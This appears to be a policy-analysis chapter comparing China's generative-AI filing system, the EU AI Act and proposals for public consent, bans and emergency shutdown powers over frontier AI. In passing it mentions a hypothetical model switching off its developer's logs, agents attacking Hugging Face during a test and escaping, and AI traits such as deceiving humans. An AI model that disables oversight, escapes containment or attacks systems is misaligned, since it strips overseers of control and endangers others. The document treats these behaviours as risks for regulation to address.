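China has checked public AI services before launch since 2023, so there are three years of evidence on how its approval system works. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is far more detailed, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the parts that most resemble approval. Neither system does much about the frontier-model dangers that worry people most, such as skill at cyberattacks. Both are still useful to anyone designing an approval rule, because officials and companies have had to prepare for them or work under them.

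### Who must apply in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The provider of a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must have the service undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the state. In practice, this phrase covers all the usual chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products for businesses.

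Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the result a "dual filing". A company files its algorithm with the central office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and its generative service with the CAC's provincial office. According to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which is based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, the algorithm filing is largely a formality, but the service filing is much harder. The company submits its own safety assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts to try the service before launch. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.

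The Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Thornbury, the invented developer from earlier sections, could therefore train a frontier model in China and use it on its own code without filing anything. The CAC would have nothing to examine when the model began switching off its logs. A company that builds an application on somebody else's filed model isn't exempt but only has to register with the local office.

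### What the Chinese tests measure

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 risks. It has been in force since November 2025. Eight of the risks are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image and the spread of false information. Nine concern discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable medical or financial answers. Staff from Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, which is formally only a recommendation but was written to support the filing process.

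The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random and check the answers by hand, and they run a similar check with software. At least 90% of the answers must be free of these risks. A separate test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones, which include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

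These averages can hide a complete failure on one subject. The bank of forbidden questions needs 500 entries, and as few as 20 of them may concern a particular risk. If a model answered all 20 questions on inciting separatism and refused the other 480, its refusal rate across the bank would be

480 ÷ 500 = 96%,

which is a pass. An official would hardly accept such a model, but officials also do their own testing. Bit Wise found no official information on what they test, though everyone interviewed agreed that content came first.

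None of the 31 risks concerns a model's ability to break into computers, help design a pathogen or escape its developer's control, so a model could pass easily and still be too dangerous to release.

### How registration became approval

China's approval system grew out of a rule that only required notice. Rules from 2022 on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, required companies to file within ten working days after opening a service to the public. The 2023 Measures refer to those rules and don't create a licence.

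Chinese officials turned filing into a form of approval by deciding when a filing counted as complete. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. A company that launches without an accepted filing hasn't met its legal duty and risks a suspension. Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide in much the same way, but she had to act every 60 days, while the Measures set no deadline for the tougher Chinese review.

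Some experts doubt that this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise contrasts Sheehan's account with that of the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that lawyers had observed many companies merely registering their assessments with local offices. By 2026 each account fitted part of the system. Applications built on a filed model needed only local registration, while a company offering its own model to the public faced the full review.

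A legislature that wants only a register can keep it from becoming an approval system by making a filing valid on receipt. If the legislature wants to require approval, it should write down the criteria and a deadline. Chinese companies face a veto without the protections a formal licensing procedure would normally give them.

### Conformity assessment in Europe

The EU bases its approval rules on how people will use a system. The AI Act treats certain sensitive uses as high-risk, and the National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among them. AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. Before selling such a system or putting it into use, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the act's requirements on matters such as data quality,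 human oversight and accuracy.

For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system. Suppose Thornbury turns its model into a tool that ranks job applicants. Thornbury's staff check the tool against the requirements, the company signs a declaration that the tool complies, and sales can begin. Thornbury faces penalties if the declaration is false, but nobody outside the company has to consent, so this isn't prior approval.

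An outside certifier, called a notified body, does have to approve some systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include, in certain circumstances, biometric systems, which identify or classify people by features such as their faces. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully followed official technical standards. AI also needs outside certification in many products whose own safety laws already require it. Notified bodies are often private companies working under contract for the provider. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) notes that scholars have criticised this relationship, which creates the same conflict of interest as letting an AI developer choose its own auditor.

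Developers in the EU can train and release general-purpose models without prior approval, however capable the models are. They must document the models and, for the most capable, manage systemic risks, for example by following the EU's code of practice. The European Commission can later restrict or recall a model. Thornbury would need an assessment for the hiring tool but not for the model it runs on.

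### Europe's delays and missing certifiers

Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved the duties for the listed uses from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, providers of AI in regulated products have until August 2, 2028, a year longer than the original act gave them. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities and certification arrangements.

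The Omnibus also clarifies when AI in a product counts as a safety component, which helps decide whether it is high-risk. AI now has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This excludes harmless convenience features, but it also gives more weight to how the provider describes its product. The regulation also tightened the rules by banning AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Authorities can enforce this ban without waiting for certifiers.

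The shortage of certifiers is most pressing for medical devices. Team-NB, an association of device certifiers, warned in 2026 that the EU can't start designating certifiers (called notified bodies) under the AI Act until the EU and its member states adopt further rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the certifiers and then have them assess the devices. Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, but the schedule is tight regardless.

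If the certifiers aren't ready in August 2028, a new device that needs a certificate can't lawfully go on sale, however safe it is. The EU might then postpone the requirement again, which would keep products on the market but leave the public without the promised check. A legislature should make sure there are enough certifiers before it sets the date when approval becomes compulsory.

### The two systems compared

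| | China: public generative AI services | EU: high-risk AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage | Before public launch | Before sale or first use, including the provider's own use |
| Criterion | 31 risks, mostly about content, including political content | Data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security |
| Decision-maker | Provincial and central offices of the CAC | Usually the provider; a notified body for some biometric systems and many regulated products |
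| Appeal | No procedure in the Measures, and usually no formal refusal to challenge | Against a notified body's decision |
| Sanction | Warnings, correction orders, suspension; blocking of foreign services | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the market |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since August 2023 | Starts December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

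China's system lets someone outside the company block a much wider range of products than the European Union's does. The EU system gives companies clearer rights, but most providers of high-risk systems will never need anyone's permission.

### Waiting times, refusals and costs

Filing in Beijing takes two months on average since the city began offering companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is shorter than the 11 months the FDA typically takes to review a new drug. But an average like this normally counts only completed filings, so it would leave out companies still adjusting their models. It also covers only one city, which has strong reasons to help its AI industry.

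Foreign companies can wait much longer. Apple launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reported the Chinese approval in July 2026, about 21 months later. It is hard to know how much of that delay the regulator caused, because Apple also needed Chinese partners, reportedly Baidu and Alibaba.

Nobody outside the government knows how many services China has rejected. The CAC announces only successful filings, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company can always adjust its model and apply again. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models were registered. This leaves roughly 168 unregistered, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted a public launch.

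There is little good evidence on compliance costs. Under the Chinese standard, a company should keep at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update them weekly, refresh its test questions monthly and employ enough people to monitor the service. Alibaba can do this easily, but a startup may struggle. EU legislators concluded in the Omnibus that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected", before most of the duties for high-risk systems had taken effect.

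Chinese officials also still have to police products after launch, despite the approval rules. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that officials dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products in the first stage of a CAC campaign against abuses of AI. This is more than ten times the number of services that have ever completed the full filing. Many of the products may have been small applications whose developers never applied for approval, so a regulator that checks only applicants would have missed them.

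### Whether approval stops innovation

China's filing requirement for generative AI services hasn't stopped companies from releasing them. Cui (2025) reported that 64 services had filed by December 2023 and 302 a year later. Another 446 followed in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By October 31, 2026, the total was 1,245 services, plus 955 registered applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). On average, about 20 services a month completed the filing in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 50 in the first ten months of 2026. DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled the best American models of the time, in January 2025, when the Interim Measures that require the filing had been in force for 17 months.

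These figures are weaker evidence for approval than they seem. A count of services measures how many products reach the public, not how original they are. The Measures also don't cover research or training, so a Chinese developer can work on its next model while officials examine the current one. A rule that required approval before training could slow the developer far more. China also blocks Western chatbots, so a Chinese company that waits two months for approval doesn't lose its home customers to ChatGPT.

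Some Chinese officials share the critics' concern. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) relayed a report that they hesitated to regulate too much in case China fell into the second tier. The CAC has promised to make filing cheaper. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up with applications.

It is too early to judge from the European Union how approval affects innovation, because no company has yet had to put a product through the high-risk rules. Any harm so far comes from preparing for the rules and from not knowing when they will start. The evidence contradicts the claim that approval stops innovation, but not the more modest claim that it delays some products and is harder on small or foreign companies.

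### Whether approval becomes control of speech

Loesel (2026) warns in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that an American review of models could follow China's path. Officials might first ask whether a model has guardrails against building cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask why its answers contradict federal policy.

China's history supports part of this warning, since officials turned a notification requirement into a veto without waiting for a new law. But political control was part of the system from the start. The Measures required services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and the agency that polices the Chinese internet ran the reviews. This makes China poor evidence on whether a review limited to hacking would expand into political control.

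The effect on what Chinese models will discuss looks large. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American ones between 0% and 2.8%. Some answers were also false. One Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, a Japanese scientist. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology can't fully explain it.

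ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect, had the lowest refusal rate of the four. This is consistent with the rules having caused the refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish causation. The CAC's own reports are more direct evidence. After a 2025 campaign, it described how companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. The restrictions also reach users abroad. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots and found that they kept to official positions even on accounts set to New York.

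Models can pick up a government's preferences without any approval rule. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's Oversight Board found that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were more than twice as likely to refuse requests to criticise a government if it restricted political speech. Another study found that Chinese state media had entered training data and could influence models' answers about China. Abolishing approval would therefore not remove political bias from models, though it would take away one powerful means of imposing it.

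The EU's criteria leave much less room for political control than China's. A certifier that checks a medical device for accuracy and human oversight has no reason to examine the political content of its output. A law requiring approval for frontier AI could limit political control further by listing the dangerous abilities the agency may test for and forbidding it to consider a model's lawful political content.

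## Requiring public consent before a project may proceed

Under prohibition until consent, the last position on the range, a project is unlawful until the public, or somebody acting for it, agrees. This can give a say to the people who will live with the project's effects. Chinese officials and European certifiers can also keep a product off the market, but neither group asks those people.

### Ways to ask the public

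A legislature can vote on whether a project may proceed, as Finland's has done for nuclear power. In 2002 its parliament voted 107 to 92 to accept the government's decision that a fifth reactor would be good for society overall, and the local council had to agree as well. Safety officials reviewed the detailed design afterwards, so members of parliament could decide whether the country wanted the reactor without judging the engineering. This would be harder with frontier models because developers release several a year. A legislature could realistically vote on a whole class of systems rather than on each model.

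In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen members of the public hear from experts, discuss the question and vote. Ireland asked an assembly of 99 citizens to consider its abortion law in 2016 and 2017. About 64% of the votes favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. The assembly could only recommend the change, which required a referendum.

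An assembly is also too small to measure opinion precisely. If 55% of the public supports a project, a random group of 99 has about a 16% chance of starting with a majority against it. Requiring a two-thirds vote for approval would make a project less likely to go ahead by luck, but would also make a popular one more likely to fail.

A review board with lay members is better suited to individual projects. American universities and hospitals already use such boards to review research on people, and the boards can refuse a study. Federal rules require at least one member who isn't a scientist and one who has no other connection to the institution. One person can meet both requirements, though, and scientists can easily outvote that person.

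Finally, a legislature can ban something and state in advance what would end the ban, as Sanders's data center bill does. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause under which the halt on construction lasts until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium". The halt would continue if Congress passed a strict AI law that didn't mention the moratorium, or passed no law at all. Deadlock, which now favours the builders, would then favour the opponents of construction.

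### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal for a conditional ban is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives its one-sentence text in full. The signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the system controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". A note published with the statement welcomes AI tools that could improve health and prosperity.

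Requiring both conditions makes sense. Scientists are the best judges of whether a method of controlling AI works, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide how much of the remaining risk everyone else should accept. The public can decide that, provided it has a reliable account of the risk.

The statement doesn't explain how to tell whether either condition has been met. It doesn't specify who would certify the consensus, how much support would count as strong, or whether "public" means one country or the whole world. A law would have to settle these points, though a petition need not. A legislature might ask a national academy of sciences to certify the consensus after open hearings, and then require 60% support in a referendum. It would also have to decide whether scientists who work for developers could take part. They know the newest models best, but many of them would profit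 if the ban ended.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on September 23, 2026. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and an approval procedure.

The permanent ban covers superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A summary that Sanders and Casar had released three weeks earlier used a wider definition, which included AI that merely matched people across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The best models of 2026 arguably fit that earlier definition.

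The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. It would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. A board of experts would advise the department. For most frontier models, the bill relies on agency approval, like the procedure in *Certified Safe*, and voters would have no direct part in the decision. The ban on superintelligence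 also has no exception for public support, and only a new act of Congress could lift it.

The bill also bans any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development,
- get around restrictions to hack into computers,
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons,
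- deceive humans, and
- modify its own functions.

This clause would probably affect companies sooner than the ban on superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release described current models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research. It also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. If the sponsors are right about current models, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use, including internally. Developers could try to remove the banned traits under the new department's supervision, but nobody has shown how to make a model that is good at understanding people but can't deceive them.

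The bill has not become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, when the current term ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In November Casar called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, a priority for the next Congress, and he thought some Republicans might support it.

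### How the United States reviewed recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that an escaped bacterium might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. Laboratories generally complied, although no law required them to. Participants in a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed in February 1975 that most of the work could resume with precautions.

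The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, created a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Its first members were scientists. In 1978 the government enlarged it to 25 members and added people with expertise in subjects such as law, ethics and the environment. The committee advised the NIH director, who made the final decisions.

The NIH's first guidelines, from June 1976, prohibited several kinds of experiment, including the cloning of genes for potent toxins and the deliberate release of altered organisms. Other experiments could go ahead if the laboratory's precautions, which ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms, matched the estimated danger. Researchers with NIH funding had to follow the guidelines, while private companies followed them voluntarily.

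The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, came closer to asking the public. When Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for moderately dangerous experiments in 1976, the city council imposed a moratorium and appointed a board of eight residents, including an engineer, a doctor, a nun and a former mayor who ran an oil business. After about four months, the board unanimously recommended allowing the research with stricter safeguards than the NIH demanded. In February 1977 the council turned this into an ordinance, which still banned the most dangerous category of experiment. Cambridge later became a leading centre of biotechnology, so public review doesn't necessarily drive an industry away.

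The national committee's role shrank as evidence of safety accumulated. In one government experiment, the DNA of a mouse virus proved far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. The NIH began exempting whole categories of experiment in 1979, and by the early 1980s most work needed only local review or none. The committee turned to gene therapy and approved the first American trial in 1990. It lost the power to approve individual trials in 1997, and in 2019 the NIH ended the committee's reviews and gave it a broader advisory role.

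This is an encouraging precedent because the authorities started with strict rules and relaxed them as they learned more. But researchers could test the feared danger cheaply in a secure laboratory, whereas some of the worst fears about AI concern systems that don't exist yet. The NIH could also enforce its rules by withholding grants, but private investors fund frontier AI, so a similar committee would need enforcement powers set out in law.

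### What the polls show

The most recent large American poll on the pace of AI surveyed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It was run by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

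A YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025 came closer than those questions to asking whether a developer should need permission. Of 2,344 British adults, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. ControlAI lobbies for bans on superintelligence and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, is working with legislators outside Britain on similar measures.

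The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before it released its statement. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% favoured the status quo. But the 64% combined people who wanted to wait until superhuman AI was proven safe and controllable with people who never wanted it. Those groups would vote differently if scientists ever agreed it was safe. The question also didn't mention public buy-in, so the poll doesn't measure how many people want a say in the decision.

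Small changes in wording can change poll results a lot. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In a Pew survey that offered one, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, so that finding is fairly reliable.

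A poll can't substitute for consent. A patient who signs a consent form permits a particular operation after hearing about its risks, which allows the surgeon to do something that would otherwise be an assault. Someone who answers a poll permits nothing and usually has no particular project in mind. Polls are more useful for showing that consent is missing. Since 64% of adults say AI is developing too fast, a developer could hardly claim strong public support for going faster. But this figure doesn't prove that the public wants a ban, because someone who wants slower development may be satisfied with audits.

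Using AI isn't consent to building more powerful AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future.

### The argument from consent

Besides defending the public's judgment, supporters of public approval argue that it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk without their agreement, even if the harm never happens. Medical researchers may not give people a dangerous experimental drug without their consent, however promising it looks. A developer that believes its next system might cause a catastrophe is imposing a much larger risk on far more people, most of whom own no share in the company. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by someone who signed the statement, argues that without a global consensus, "the risks will be shared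 by all, but the upside won't".

Taken literally, the principle that everyone put at risk must consent would forbid almost everything. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and no driver can ask them all. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians benefit from roads too, and elected governments set the traffic rules. On this view, a frontier developer needs approval from a process that represents the people at risk and gives them a share of the benefits, but it doesn't need each person's consent.

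A majority vote is a weaker form of consent than a signature, because it binds people who voted no. People who are ill now might also reasonably object that they never agreed to wait for a cure that AI could have found. Endangering someone is morally different from failing to help them, but that distinction becomes less convincing as the likely benefits grow. The consent argument is therefore strongest for a project that might kill huge numbers of people, and weak for an ordinary product whose users bear most of the risk.

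### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that the public knows enough to decide, and few people could explain how a developer trains a model. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that negative feeling in the United States has risen along with familiarity. This suggests that opposition isn't simply due to ignorance, though the two could have risen together for unrelated reasons. The Cambridge board is better evidence that the public can decide, because its members started with little knowledge of the science and reached a decision that researchers could work with.

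Public opinion can also change during a project, after an accident or a medical breakthrough. A company can't spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model if next month's poll might stop it. A law could solve this by making each consent valid for one training run and a stated set of uses, and reopening the decision only after a serious incident.

It is less clear who should ask the question. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. A vote in Congress would be lawful, but many people might not feel represented by it. A citizens' assembly followed by a referendum could earn more trust, although the United States has never held a national referendum.

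Bans can also deprive society of useful technology. Casar told reporters that his bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But several of the precursor traits have good uses. A model that can break into computers can help defenders find weaknesses in their systems, and one that speeds up AI research might also speed up safety research. The critic Gary Marcus, who has long argued for an AI agency, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But he opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. A ban with stated conditions for lifting it, like the one in the 2025 statement, would address his objection to permanence but not to one country acting alone.

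The hardest objection to answer is that if Americans refuse consent and a Chinese company builds the same system, Americans face the danger anyway and have less influence over it. President Trump has repeatedly described AI as a race that the United States must win. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but its domestic ban would take effect whether or not any were reached. Casar replied to the companies that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulating them, but it doesn't address what happens if other countries continue.

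A country could instead make its ban depend on equivalent bans elsewhere, though each government might then wait for the others to go first. The consent argument supports an international agreement, because people in Kenya or Brazil would face the same danger from an uncontrollable system, and American voters can't consent on their behalf.

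## Giving approval legal force and catching violations

No matter who grants approval, the rule requiring it has to withstand lawsuits from companies it blocks, and someone has to detect companies that proceed without asking. Many leading frontier developers are American, so whether the rule holds up in court depends heavily on United States law.

### What American law requires

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to give clear authorization before an agency takes control of something with great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used this doctrine in 2022 to rule that the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't use a general clean-air law to shift the country's power generation away from coal. An agency that tried to license frontier models under an old, general statute would probably lose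 in court for the same reason. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, concludes that a prior-approval system needs a new act of Congress.

The agency would then have to write rules. It must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and answer the important ones before a rule binds anyone, and companies can challenge the result in court. Even a quick rulemaking takes about a year, and by then the rule may describe models that nobody uses. Mark and Scher regard these limits on rulemaking as the largest obstacle to approval. The problem looks manageable, though, because a decision on one company's application isn't a rule, so it doesn't need public comment. Congress could put the main criteria in the statute, let the agency apply them model by model, and leave only details such as test procedures to rulemaking.

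The First Amendment is a different kind of limit because Congress can't change it by passing a law. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Whether this affects AI models depends on which parts of a model count as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, because people don't communicate by exchanging trillions of numbers. They draw on the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who challenged the export licensing of his encryption program in the 1990s. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999, but it limited its ruling to source code, which people can read. It later withdrew the opinion, so the question is still open. A developer could also argue that blocking a model blocks the speech of everyone who would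 have written with it.

Even if a court accepted that argument, Mark and Scher expect approval to survive as an "administrative prior restraint", a licensing scheme with enough procedural protection for the applicant. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court required a short deadline and a quick court decision in film censorship. Those protections are worth including in any approval law, since nobody knows how courts will classify weights.

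Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend. The government would declare certain findings secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does for the design of nuclear weapons, and researchers could not publish them. This would be a classic prior restraint, because it forbids people to share ideas. The government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1971 it failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. A paper on training models more cheaply would rarely meet this test, because there would be several steps between its publication and any catastrophe. Prosecuting a leak is also awkward, since the trial may reveal more of the secret.

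### Export controls and consumer protection

The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models show how broadly the government can use existing export law. But that law covers transfers to foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic disabled it for everyone. Export law wouldn't stop a company from training a model in Texas and letting its American staff use it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broader power over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, according to CBS News. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

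The FTC can obtain internal records that California's emergency office can't, which makes this a serious investigation, but its power is a weak substitute for approval. The agency mostly acts after a company has misled or harmed people, and it generally can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on such practices. It usually negotiates an order, then fines the company if it breaks the order. Deception cases also depend on what a company has promised, so a developer that promises little about safety has less to fear.

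### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would give officials explicit power to stop a model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
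| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | No limit stated |
| Appeal to the department | A hearing, with a decision within 30 days | Reconsideration within five days; silence means no |
| Appeal to a court | Normally only after the 90-day order | Petition within 60 days of the order |
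| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $10 million a day, and 10 years in prison if willful | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act is the more complete of the two. It would cover developers of models above 10^26 operations that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. They would have to register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. The largest developers would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would examine internal use as well as releases, report at least every six months, and alert the Secretary to an imminent catastrophe within 72 hours. It would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which nobody knows how to measure. The department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which is strange because the computation needed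 for a given capability keeps falling.

The emergency power would cover training, release and internal use, more than any current American law does. It would be the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not issue another order like the one against Fable unless they gave a different reason, such as an ordinary security concern.

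The bill's appeal procedure is weak because it is slow. If Commerce had acted against Anthropic under the bill on June 12, the company could have asked for a hearing that day, but the department would have had until July 12 to decide, eleven days after Fable was back online. No judge could have reviewed the order in the meantime, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. If courts decide that models are speech, they could strike down the provision because of this delay.

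The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to cut off users or shut a system down. It covers companies that offer a system to others through a hosted or similar service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the bill leaves out models used only internally and perhaps new models, although the department could change the definitions. Its list of incidents also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. One could argue that an agent that has broken out is no longer in a test, but the bill should make that explicit.

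Congress has moved slowly. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Like the Sanders and Casar bill, these bills expire in early January 2027 unless they pass first.

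Neither bill requires prior approval. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closer. It would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### The request to pause cryptography research

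In December 2026 a dispute over encryption raised the question of whether a government can control AI research itself. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China might steal it. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relayed a New York Times report that the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

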